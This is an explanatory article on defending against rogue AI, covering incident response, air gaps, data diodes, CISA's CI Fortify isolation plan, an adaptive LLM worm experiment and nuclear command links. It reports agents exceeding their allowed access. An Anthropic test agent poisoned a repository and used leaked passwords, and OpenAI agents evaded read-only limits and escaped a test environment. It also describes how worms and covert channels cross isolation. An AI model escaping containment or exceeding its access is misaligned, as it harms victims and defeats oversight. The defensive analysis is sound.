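# Defences against rogue AI: isolating critical infrastructure, keeping dangerous systems off-line, and building programs to hunt hostile ones

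## What are these defences meant to stop?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and users, whether by accident or by someone's design. People have proposed several defences. Operators could disconnect nuclear plants, power grids, waterworks and air traffic control from outside networks so that the AI could not reach them. Laboratories could keep their most dangerous systems off-line. Governments could shut down networks or the computers running the AI. Engineers could build obedient programs to find and remove the hostile one.

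Most AI safety research aims to keep such a system from arising at all. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, starts by noting that very little work covers what to do once a system is already operating outside human control. Gruetzemacher uses the definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It covers situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. An emergency plan can be worth having only if control can be regained, and someone then has to decide how much damage to accept in carrying it out. If regaining control is impossible, only work done in advance could have made a difference.

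Most current AI systems are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce text and computer code. A trained model is stored as a file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have copies.

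A model file does nothing by itself. It becomes an agent when somebody adds software that lets it pursue a goal with little or no human direction, by taking actions such as running commands on a computer or sending messages. Matsuoka (2026) emphasises this difference in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The harm an agent can do depends on the passwords, permissions and connections that the added software gives it. The case for keeping dangerous systems off-line is that a model on a machine with no network link cannot contact anyone, even if its weights encode malicious behaviour.

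Operational technology, or OT, means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. An intruder can do more harm through OT than by stealing a password file from the same organisation's office computers, because a false command to a breaker can black out a district. A botnet is a set of compromised computers that someone controls together without their owners' consent. Criminals have run botnets for decades, mostly to send spam or flood websites with traffic, and the owners often never notice.

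### Accident and hostile design

An AI can slip out of control while doing what someone asked, by pursuing the task past the limits that people thought they had set. The Siasat Daily's *The AI race is the danger, say the people who built it* retells one such case, from an account that the AI developer Anthropic published in July 2026. In what was supposed to be a test exercise, an Anthropic agent placed a malicious file in a public software repository that programmers trust. Within an hour, 15 real systems had installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, whose passwords leaked, and the agent used them to get into the company's database.

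Trouble can also come from many agents interacting. Agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were supposed to have what was in effect read-only access to the internet. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they discovered an old and largely dormant German programmers' wiki that accepted changes through the kind of web request they could still make. They used it as a noticeboard, leaving roughly 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 invented identities to trade answers and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has since called the episode an example of misalignment, the field's word for a system pursuing something other than what its developers intended. In the best-known incident of this type, OpenAI agents that had got out of a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

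In a case of hostile use that same month, AI agents attacked Taiwanese government systems over four days. The Israeli security company Dream found an online archive of 1,395 working files from the attack. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты самостоятельно провели 12 волн атак на госсистемы Тайваня, взломав 85 аккаунтов*, a Russian-language article based on Dream's report, gives the fullest account. The attack came in 12 waves, with up to eight agents working at once on separate jobs, and the results of each wave shaped the plan for the next. Starting from a single target, the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 user accounts and obtained data on more than 2,500 employees. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, adds that the attackers then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. The attackers had built their system from two free agent programs,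 neither designed for attacks.

The Financial Times named the victim, which Dream had not done. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs then confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026).

The attack was less autonomous than the headlines suggested. Dream called it an "almost autonomous attack", according to The Insider. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* carries a ministry statement that described a mixture of manual work and agents. Cris Thomas of the code security company Semgrep told the same reporters that somebody still had to choose whom to attack. The agents downloaded official sample code for the government's login system and found several possible flaws in it, but none led to a confirmed break-in. They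 succeeded through a simpler weakness, an application with three entrances that had no password. At the nuclear safety agency, the agents scanned for vulnerabilities, which is reconnaissance in an office network and falls far short of reaching a reactor's controls.

The same division of labour has since appeared on a larger scale. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), an espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days in October. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them. A person picked the targets and set the goals, and the model chose which commands to run.

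The agents in these hostile campaigns did what their operators wanted, so none of them was a rogue AI. The campaigns are relevant here because it would be a small step for an operator to create a rogue AI deliberately, by telling the agents to keep spreading and giving up the means of calling them back. Defenders would then have nobody to arrest, deter or negotiate with who could stop it.

### What a rogue AI would need in order to persist

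Gruetzemacher lists five things an out-of-control AI would depend on: data centres, networks, electricity generation and distribution, factories, and autonomous robots. It would need all five to operate at global scale, but only some of them to survive in one place or region.

A rogue AI would need computing power, networks and electricity from the start, and factories and robots later. Chips fail, disks wear out and power lines come down in storms, and at present people do nearly all of the replacing and repairing. An AI that had lost people's cooperation would depend on hardware with a limited life until it could make and install its own. But it could keep paying or deceiving people, which weakens this limit.

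Each dependency gives defenders something to take away. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training body, points out in Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that a botnet uses hijacked devices at almost no running cost, whereas a swarm of AI agents needs models and the computing power to run them. He calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the agents use a commercial model, the company that sells it can watch for abuse and cut them off. If they use a model with published weights, nobody can cut off their access to it, but somebody still has to find the hardware to run it.

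Commercial controls on AI have already failed a few times. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen malicious users switch to open models after running into the safeguards on Claude, Anthropic's model. The remaining means of control is the hardware.

### A worm that brings its own model

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the hardware would limit an AI. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Like every worm before it, WannaCry had a fixed set of methods of attack, and patching the flaws they exploited was enough to stop it.

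The team's worm uses a language model to examine each machine it reaches and work out an attack for that machine, rather than relying on a fixed set of attacks. If one attack fails, it tries another. The model has published weights and is small enough to run on a single GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. The worm installs a copy of the model on each infected machine that has such a chip, and infected machines without one send their queries to a machine that has it. The attacker therefore pays nothing for computing, no vendor can cut the worm off, and there is no central computer whose removal would end the spread.

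The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on a sealed-off virtual network of 33 machines: Linux servers, Windows systems and small connected devices. They had planted common, real-world weaknesses on every machine. No human steered the worm during a run.

| Average over 15 runs of seven days | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses correctly identified | 31.3 (± 1.7) |
| Machines on which the worm gained elevated access | 23.1 (± 3.9) of 33 |
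| Machines to which it copied itself | 20.4 (± 3.2) of 33 |
| Generations of copying | 5.1 (± 1.1), at most 7 |

So the worm ended up on about 62 per cent of the network. (The paper also gives 73.8 per cent as the share it broke into, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses found gives 73.8.) The worm also read published warnings about three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, and exploited them. That is probably the paper's worst news for anyone running a large organisation. WannaCry did global damage even though a patch for the flaw it used had been available for months. A worm that acts on a warning within days leaves far less time to patch.

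Every machine on the test network had a way in, so the figures show how far the worm spreads among weak machines and are a poor guide to the average machine outside the lab. The worm was also slow, spreading to about twenty machines in a week. But the researchers built in features to contain it and left out anything that would help it hide, so a hostile author would start with a more dangerous worm. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026, grades controlled demonstrations separately from confirmed incidents so that nobody reports a laboratory worm as one loose on the public internet.

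Matsuoka also uses arithmetic that helps show what isolation has to achieve. Spread of this type behaves like an epidemic, growing if each infected machine or agent infects more than one other on average and dying away if it infects fewer. With several classes of agent, the count has to include infections between classes. If an infected agent infects 0.8 others of its own class and 0.3 of the other class, neither class could keep the outbreak going alone, but the outbreak grows because the total is 1.1. These averages form a matrix *B*. Its spectral radius ρ(*B*), the size of its largest eigenvalue, is the factor by which the outbreak multiplies in each generation once it has settled into a pattern. In Matsuoka's example, which uses assumed figures, ρ(*B*) is 1.092. Cutting external connections and stopping the infection from persisting on a cleaned machine reduce it to 0.381. At that rate,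 100 infections lead to about 38, then 15, then 6.

Even imperfect isolation can therefore end an outbreak if it pushes that factor below one and keeps it there. The analogy's weakness is that an AI worm might look for a way round the quarantine, which a virus does not do. If it did, the factor would gradually rise again, and a single surviving copy could restart the outbreak.

### Could a swarm take over the internet?

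On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. Franzen quotes his worry that in 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", with damage that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei extrapolates from the Hugging Face incident, where he thinks a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage, according to the essay as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. The essay's remedies all come before any escape: outside monitors inside the laboratories, permission for American companies to agree on safety standards, and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026),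 coordination with authoritarian governments.

Security specialists quickly objected. Sabin notes that Amodei gave few specifics and that the agents in the Hugging Face case were taking a hacking test with their safety filters switched off. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* has the more substantial replies, which concern the internet's diversity and the scarcity of chips. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, pointed out that the internet is a network of networks, joined by millions of routers from different manufacturers running different operating systems, so it has no central switch or single system to compromise. John Thickstun of Cornell University doubted that agents could get the computing power. Advanced chips are in short supply, governments restrict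 their export, and an AI would need human help to get many more of them. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas made a similar point about criminals, who he thinks will not pose this danger until they have enough dedicated computing for long enough.

The worm experiment weakens both points, especially the one about diversity. A mixture of systems slowed older worms because each carried a fixed list of exploits, but Guan and colleagues' worm moved between Linux, Windows and small devices in a single run. Misra's argument still has force for the routers that carry the traffic, since the experiment targeted servers, workstations and devices at the edges of a network. A swarm could take over a great many computers at the edges and form a very large botnet without controlling the routes between them, so it would not control the internet.

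Chip scarcity still limits rogue AI, but mainly when it needs a large model. The worm stole its computing power, so it needed neither money for chips nor a willing human supplier. It could do this only because its model fits on one GPU, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the most capable models are too large for a worm to carry. For now, a rogue AI would have to choose between a small model, which can run on scattered stolen machines where it is hard to find, and a highly capable one, which needs something like a data centre, with a fixed location and a power supply. Each improvement in small models eases this trade-off, so it may not last.

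Amodei's claim about "the entire internet" is probably too strong if taken literally. But "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster," Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News. Vardi worries more that an out-of-control AI will cause an industrial disaster, quite possibly without planning any harm. For example, a system told to test security may do so by breaking it. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that a swarm could have global effects by compromising only a few widely used software providers. If they are right, the systems to protect first are those where a wrong command does physical damage or where breaking into one gives access to thousands of others.

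### The stages of a response

Gruetzemacher describes a sequence of steps for responding to a loss of control, similar to the one security teams follow after an ordinary break-in.

- **Detect.** Someone has to notice. By Dream's account the Taiwanese campaign ran for four days at the beginning of July, and the National Institute of Cyber Security's alerts began on 20 July.
- **Verify.** Is it really an AI outside anyone's control, or a criminal, a foreign service, a fault? A drastic measure against a false alarm would be a disaster of its own.
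- **Contain.** Containment stops the AI from spreading or acting, by taking away something it depends on. It need not destroy the AI.
- **Neutralise.** Neutralisation removes the AI so that it does not return when containment ends. Without this step, lifting the containment puts everyone back where they started.
- **Recover.** People restore what the AI damaged, and what the containment damaged too.

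The middle of this sequence depends heavily on what the system is doing. Gruetzemacher calls an incident adversarial when the AI itself works against human control, and accidental when the trouble comes from how systems interact or how much people have come to depend on them. An AI that nobody meant to create can still be an adversary in this sense. If automated systems have only driven one another into a spiral, breaking the connection between them may end it, and an automatic circuit breaker like those that halt stock trading would be enough. An adversarial AI adapts, and may leave dormant copies on scattered devices or persuade someone to spare it, so Gruetzemacher proposes measures that escalate with the severity of the incident.

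Permanently isolating critical infrastructure and keeping dangerous systems off-line are preparations made before anyone detects a threat. Emergency isolation, shutting down networks and switching off computers are forms of containment. Counter-agents, the obedient programs that hunt a hostile one, could help with detection and containment, but their distinctive job is neutralisation. Power and water systems that can run while cut off would shorten the recovery and make it easier for someone to order containment.

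## How is a control system cut off from the internet, and does the separation hold?

Operators isolate control systems to very different degrees, and people in the industry often call a system "air-gapped" when it is still connected to another network. A pumping station, for example, might have a controller that reads the water level in a tank and starts and stops two pumps. Staff at head office want to see the level, the flow and any alarms, but they never need to send a command because the controller can do its job alone. The connection therefore has to let readings out and should let nothing in.

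The utility has four main options, from weakest to strongest.

| Option | What it blocks | What can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule | Connections that the rule does not allow | Malicious replies over allowed connections; anyone able to change the rule |
| Segmented network | Direct contact between office computers and the controller | An intruder who first takes over the zone in between, or equipment that both zones share |
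| Data diode | Every network message from outside | Updates carried in by hand, USB sticks, contractors' laptops, suppliers' parts |
| Air gap | Every network message in either direction | The same hand-carried items as with a diode |

(USB sticks, laptops and parts get past a firewall or a segmented network too.)

A firewall compares traffic with a list of rules and drops whatever the rules do not allow. The utility could let the station open a connection to one server at head office and refuse every connection from outside. But the server has to reply, if only to confirm that the data arrived, so an intruder who controls the server can put something malicious in a reply. The rule is also a setting that anyone who takes over the firewall can change.

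The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July got past a barrier of this type, according to the cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan. Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, a Czech report on a talk by Vaughan, reports that the agents were isolated only by an "internet off" setting on a shared cloud computer, without any physical disconnection, and that they got around it through one internal service the engineers had overlooked.

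Segmentation divides a network into zones and limits what passes between them. In *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends a buffer zone between office systems and OT. The pumping station would leave its readings on a server in the buffer zone for head office to collect, so no office computer would contact the controller.

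Dividing a network into zones protects a control system better if the zones share no equipment. Many companies use virtual local area networks, in which one physical switch carries several networks and its configuration keeps them apart. *CI Fortify* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate and its foreign partners, calls such controls minimally effective and accepts them only as a stopgap. Physical separation means that the office and control networks share no switch, router, repeater or computer, and that nobody on the office network can control the backup generator.

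A utility with stations spread across a county may not own a cable to each one. For the other stations, the Directorate's fallback is to treat the telephone company's network as hostile and put a dedicated encryption device at each end of the link. Encryption stops an intruder on that network from reading or forging messages, but the link can still go down.

A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. In a common design, a light source on the station's side shines down a fibre to a sensor on the other side, and there is no fibre back. An attacker cannot use a stolen password or a software flaw to send a command through it, because the station has nothing to receive one with. Ordinary network software waits for an acknowledgement of what it sends, and the diode blocks that as well. Engineers therefore put a computer on each side, one to acknowledge the controller's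 data locally and one to pass the data on to head office. The Directorate warns that a badly installed diode can drop these acknowledgements and disrupt operations. The station also can't receive anything else from outside, such as the correct time, so it needs its own clock.

With a full air gap, somebody has to drive out and read the tank level or bring it back on a USB stick. Authorised staff have to get past the same gates and guards as an intruder every time they want an alarm log or billing data, as Owl Cyber Defense's *Air-Gapped Networks and Data Diodes* points out. (The company sells diodes.)

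The trade article *SCADA Security's Air Gap Fairy Tale* does not count a diode as a true air gap, since information still crosses it. That definition is fair, but the difference matters little to the pumping station, because an air gap and a diode both block every network command from outside and leave the same other ways in. The air gap also keeps secrets from leaking out over the network, but a pumping station has few. The air gap may even be riskier here, because people who cannot get readings over a wire will carry them on USB sticks, which nearly all the known attacks on isolated networks have used.

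Many supposedly air-gapped networks have outside connections. Engineers who need remote access and cannot get it tend to set up a mobile hotspot, and assessors typically find such connections, according to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *The Air Gap Myth and Reality*. Vaughan cites a CISA report on voting systems in which the air gap was often only assumed, and assessors took full control of networks within hours or days. Many other operators do not attempt an air gap. The search company Censys has counted 134,000 industrial control systems that anyone can reach from the internet, according to Patrick Miller in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026). *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that much of the equipment involved in this year's attacks on American waterworks should never have been on-line.

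### How attackers have crossed air gaps

In 2008 a worm called Agent.btz got into the US military's classified networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, gave the first official account two years later in *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010). He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which someone plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The gap was supposed to stop data moving from the unclassified network to the classified one, but according to CHDS's *2008 Cyberattack United States DoD*, Lynn later explained that the person was using a thumb drive to move it by hand.

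The worm was a variant of one that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk, and turning off a Windows feature that automatically runs programs from a newly inserted drive would have stopped it. Yet the clean-up took nearly 14 months, according to Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, and the Pentagon banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer after more than a month.

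It is unclear whether any secrets leaked. The classified networks were barely connected to the internet, so the worm may have had no way to send data out or receive commands. Although the isolation failed to keep the worm out, it probably did a lot to keep anyone from using it. Some of the officers who cleaned up the worm doubted that a government was behind it, though Lynn stood by the claim.

By the time researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010, it had reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. It spread on USB drives, using a flaw in Windows that let its code run as soon as someone viewed the drive's contents. Once it found the right controllers, it changed the speed of the centrifuges they ran and showed the plant's operators normal readings. Its developers knew in detail what equipment the plant used and wrote the whole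 attack in advance, so the worm could do physical damage without further instructions. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it.

Spies have used the same route ever since. ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, compared all 17 sets of malware then known to target isolated networks, some of them written 15 years apart. All 17 crossed the gap on USB drives and attacked Windows. All were used for some form of espionage, and at least one could also do sabotage. Over three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on the Windows feature that runs programs automatically, so a few simple precautions would have blocked most of them.

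Newer cases fit the pattern. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air-gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that very probably wanted confidential files from machines with no internet connection. Park's *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (2026) describes a North Korean campaign that the security company Zscaler found in December 2025. One of the campaign's programs uses USB drives to carry commands to isolated machines and bring stolen data back. Another replaces the files on a drive with lookalikes, so the owner infects the next computer by opening what seems to be an ordinary document.

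These attackers had little control once they were inside. In about half of the cases that ESET compared, data could only come out, so nobody could update the malware or give it instructions beyond the few fixed tasks it carried out. Most of the two-way tools accepted only a small set of commands, and each exchange had to wait for someone to carry a drive across and back. An AI directing an attack from outside would face the same delay.

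An AI carried on a USB stick could decide for itself what to do next. A stick can easily hold a model like the one in Guan and colleagues' worm. But that model needs a GPU, and the control network of a waterworks seldom has one, so the model would run very slowly there or not at all. That obstacle would disappear if the utility installed an AI server on the isolated network.

### Leaking data by sound, light and radio

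In a separate line of research that gets a lot of press, Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel has spent years showing that a computer with no network connection can still leak data through its physical side effects. In the attack described in *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024), malware reads and writes memory in a timed pattern so that the wiring gives off a faint radio signal, which a nearby antenna picks up. Activity stands for a one and silence for a zero.

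In tests on three desktop computers, the signal carried seven metres without errors at about 100 bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second it carried three metres, with 2 to 4 per cent of the bits wrong. At that speed, an attacker could steal a long encryption key in four seconds or follow someone's typing live. A 10-gigabyte model file would take about two and a half years, and the receiver would have to stay within a few metres the whole time.

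Researchers have used the sound and light that computers produce to send data across air gaps. *Mind The Gap* (2024) surveys the acoustic methods, including one that sends data up to four metres through the mechanical noise of an inkjet printer. According to CPS-VO's *Mind the Air Gap*, Guri's team has made computers up to nine metres apart exchange data using only their loudspeakers, at frequencies too high for people to hear.

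Nearly all of this work concerns getting data out of an already infected machine, and the infection still has to arrive on a USB drive, in a spare part or with an insider. One exception, a method that uses the infrared lights in surveillance cameras, can also send commands in, but only to malware already in place.

ESET found no confirmed case of anyone using such a channel in a real attack, and urges defenders to deal with USB drives before worrying about radio waves. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) counters that the most secure sites already forbid or restrict USB drives, which might push attackers towards sound and light. That could be true of a weapons laboratory, but ESET's priorities are clearly right for a waterworks, because an AI trying to stop the pumps doesn't need to get any data out.

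### CI Fortify

Permanent air gaps are rare, so governments now prepare operators to disconnect in an emergency. Tenable's *The Big Red Button and the Kill Switch* describes an earlier proposal, from 2000, under which critical organisations would regularly test their ability to disconnect and, on the president's order, go off-line until an attack was over.

CISA launched a programme along these lines, CI Fortify, on 5 May 2026. It assumes that in a conflict, telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and attackers will "have some access to the OT network", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Operators should be able to run safely in isolation for weeks to months. Australia had already set a target of three months in October 2025, according to TechInformed. Under CI Fortify, operators stay connected in normal times but keep the ability to disconnect. CISA officials stress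 that this differs from traditional air-gapping, according to CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026).

On 28 July the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA, the FBI and foreign partners published detailed instructions for isolating critical infrastructure. Plumb (2026), in *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*, names Britain, Canada and New Zealand among the countries involved. Under the instructions, an operator first lists the smallest set of systems that can deliver its service. Next it identifies the customers who cannot do without the service, such as hospitals or military bases, and sets a target for each in megawatts or gallons a day. It then groups its equipment by how critical and how exposed it is.

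The fourth step is probably the most tedious. The operator has to find and write down every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote access, cloud services, mobile and satellite links, and lines to neighbouring utilities. Only then can it choose where to build the points at which it will disconnect, which is the fifth step. The last is to write an isolation plan and rehearse it. The Directorate gives an example of a gradual plan for an imaginary electricity transmission company:

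1. Stop remote workers from reaching the OT.
2. Stop staff on the premises from reaching it remotely.
3. Cut every link between the OT and other networks.
4. Cut the less important links to other OT networks.
5. Isolate the OT and other vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage. It should rehearse with all its vital systems at once, because a partial test can miss a dependency. It should also keep a paper copy of the plan. After disconnecting, staff keep testing whether messages can still get through, in case someone has reconnected something by mistake or on purpose.

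The dependencies are often routine services. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), a notice from the American water sector's security information service, warns of control systems that rely on the office network's login server, address directory, clock or backups. If a pumping station's operators log in through a server at head office, disconnecting the station could lock them out of their own controls. Software licences can cause the same problem, because some industrial programs check in with a server elsewhere. CISA has asked suppliers to identify any contract or licence terms that would stop a customer from disconnecting, even for an exercise.

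Critics mostly accept the doctrine but doubt that operators will carry it out. James Winebrenner, whose company Elisity sells network security, told CSO Online that most operators cannot list the third parties they are supposed to disconnect from. Richard Forno of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, expects many companies to refuse to pay for the standby equipment. Utilities that run their control software in the cloud or let a supplier manage their protective relays probably have the most to change, as POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* points out.

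The plan has a more basic weakness against a rogue AI, because somebody has to notice the threat and disconnect the system before the AI gets in. Miller cites a Microsoft report on a Chinese-aligned group that used an AI attack tool this autumn. In several cases the group had privileged access to a victim's cloud systems within three hours of first contact. A company that takes two days to work through five stages would be far too late. If the AI has already reached the control network, disconnecting stops anyone outside from directing it and stops it from spreading further, but does not remove it. Duncan Greatwood of the security company Xage makes the same point about human intruders in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. That is why CI Fortify pairs isolation with recovery, in which staff practise rebuilding the systems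 from clean backups while still cut off.

### What isolation costs

CISA (2026) calls physical isolation the most "risk-effective" solution, but isolated systems go without several things that normally keep them safe.

Isolation makes a control system harder to patch, because updates have to be brought in on removable media, the route that Agent.btz and Stuxnet took. Careful sites first scan each drive on a separate machine, but the Directorate notes that this machine may also stop receiving updates, and then it will miss new malware. Losing network updates matters less for a control system than for an office. CISA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for Industrial Control Systems* recommends that operators test patches before applying them, and Miller argues that control systems have never been able to patch as fast as attackers move. If an AI can exploit a flaw within days of its publication,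 as Guan and colleagues' worm did, a control system that waits months for a patch is exposed for most of that time whether or not it has a network connection. Miller concludes that its owner should concentrate on keeping attackers from reaching it.

Monitoring is harder to replace. Security companies discover new malware largely through reports that their products send from customers' machines, and machines on an isolated network do not send them. ESET blames this for delays in detection, and several of the tools it studied had been active for many years before anyone exposed them. A diode helps because it can send the station's logs to outside analysts while letting nothing in.

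Isolation also makes repairs harder. A supplier's engineer who used to log in from another city has to travel, and in a widespread emergency every utility will want the same engineers, fuel and treatment chemicals in the same week. Bill Moore of Xona Systems argues that suppliers will still need remote access during a crisis, through a narrow channel that records everything they do. His company sells such channels, but assessors keep finding hotspots, which suggests that some staff will secretly set up their own remote access if operators forbid it and offer no alternative.

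Isolation also breaks automatic processes that cross the boundary, such as billing and power dispatch, so people have to do that work by hand. CISA advises operators to practise manual control regularly.

### Disconnect everything dangerous, or make it less dangerous?

Vaughan's proposal is simpler and more drastic than CI Fortify. He would permanently take systems off public networks if their takeover could endanger large numbers of people, and leave everything else connected. His list covers control of the power grid, drinking water and sewage treatment, settlement of national payments, air traffic control, emergency dispatch centres, and the command of weapons. These systems would keep running on private lines, with data diodes wherever information has to leave. He answers the objection about cost by saying that power companies own so much unused optical fibre along their routes that they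 rent it out.

The reasoning is that firewalls and segmented networks always depended on skilled attackers' time being scarce, and AI has ended that scarcity. A skilled person used to need weeks to find the one badly configured machine in a network. Vaughan thinks making AI models trustworthy is a research problem with no deadline, whereas limiting what they can reach is engineering that people already know how to do, and an operator can unplug a cable without anyone else's consent.

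His second, less obvious rule is to install no AI inside the isolated network. An air gap doesn't protect against a system the operator installs behind it, and companies already sell agent software for fully disconnected sites. Under this rule, a model outside the network could read data that comes out through a diode, but it could never control a valve. This seems right. The worm experiment gives another reason to keep AI out, since hardware that runs a helpful model could also run a hostile one.

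Vaughan concedes that Stuxnet crossed an air gap, but he overstates the protection that isolation gives. He argues that it protects against software, though not against an intelligence service with an agent inside, so an attack that a machine might otherwise stumble into needs a person, a plan and physical presence. Yet most of the tools in ESET's comparison let attackers work entirely from a distance. They infect an ordinary office computer and wait for an employee to unknowingly carry a USB drive across the gap. An AI could also use an unwitting employee this way.

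Vaughan also discusses the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack, which stopped fuel deliveries on the American east coast although the intruders hit the billing system, not the pipeline controls. He takes it as a reason to draw the boundary only where physical damage is possible. But it also shows that isolating the controls may not keep the service going if the company cannot operate without its office systems. His proposal mostly leaves out that problem, which CI Fortify does address.

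Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has argued for more than a decade for redesigning systems rather than disconnecting them wholesale, an approach it calls consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. Steffenson, in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, shares Vaughan's worry that AI now finds flaws faster than defenders can fix them. The laboratory's engineers identify the functions that must not fail, work out exactly how the equipment delivers them, and redesign the system so that no digital command can cause the worst outcomes.

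At the pumping station, the worst outcome might be a burst main. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever command the controller sends, and a float switch wired directly to the motor can stop the pump before the tank overflows. An intruder could still switch the pumps off or run them at the wrong times, but the main would not burst, and the utility could send somebody to work the pumps by hand.

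This type of protection works however the intruder got in, including on a contractor's laptop or in a supplier's part. It works against an AI too, because a spring has no software to hack and needs no operator who could be persuaded. But engineers have to think of each bad outcome beforehand, and a clever adversary may look for one they missed. The protection also limits damage but does not guarantee service. If an AI stopped the pumps at hundreds of stations on the same day, whole cities could run out of water even if every main stayed intact.

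Steffenson argues that redesign is becoming competitive on cost as spending on ordinary cyber defence rises, but gives no figures. Redesign looks like the better place to start for pumps, turbines and other heavy machinery, though a utility could fit both a relief valve and a data diode in the same year. Vaughan's approach is better for payments and emergency dispatch, where the harm comes from false or missing information, which a relief valve can't prevent.

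## Can nuclear weapons and reactors be kept out of a machine's reach?

Nuclear weapons and power reactors are already much better isolated than a typical waterworks, but only the reactors can do without outside connections. Operators can make a reactor safe by shutting it down and keeping it cool, and nobody outside the plant needs to send it an urgent command. Nuclear forces have to stay in contact with the head of government even during an attack. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe an "always/never" requirement, under which the system must always carry out a president's order to launch and never allow a launch by accident or without that order. A complete air gap would help prevent accidental or unauthorised launches, but it would also stop the president's order from getting through.

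### From a warning to a launch

The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that it consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust within minutes of lift-off. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missile. If officers think an attack may be under way, they set up an emergency conference with the president, who alone can order a launch. The order goes out as a short coded message, and crews check its codes before they act. A missile fired from another continent takes less than thirty minutes to arrive, so the president might have only a few minutes to decide.

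| Link | How isolated it is | Where people act |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Military sensors, joined by satellite and long-distance links | Crews judge whether a signal is a missile |
| Assessment | Guarded command centres that depend on data from many networks | Officers decide how much confidence to place in the warning |
| Decision | Secure lines, some of them over commercial infrastructure | The president decides |
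| Order | Several parallel routes by cable, radio, aircraft and satellite | Officers send the message and crews check its codes |
| Launch | The most isolated link: silos have their own buried cables, and submarines at sea mostly just listen | At least two people have to act together |

Isolation is strongest at the launchers. Dedicated cables connect each underground control centre for America's land-based missiles to its silos, and until 2019 part of the network that carries orders to the forces used eight-inch floppy disks. Old and isolated equipment still fails, as it did in 2010, when a badly seated circuit card caused a base in Wyoming to lose normal contact with 50 missiles for most of an hour.

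The radio links are more exposed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that a Pentagon review in the 1990s found that outsiders could get into a transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines. He wrote that the Navy then overhauled how crews verify an order.

Because nuclear forces rely partly on commercial lines, a government that shut down public networks to contain a rogue AI could lose some of its own nuclear communications. Another nuclear power might also mistake the shutdown for preparation for an attack.

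### False alarms

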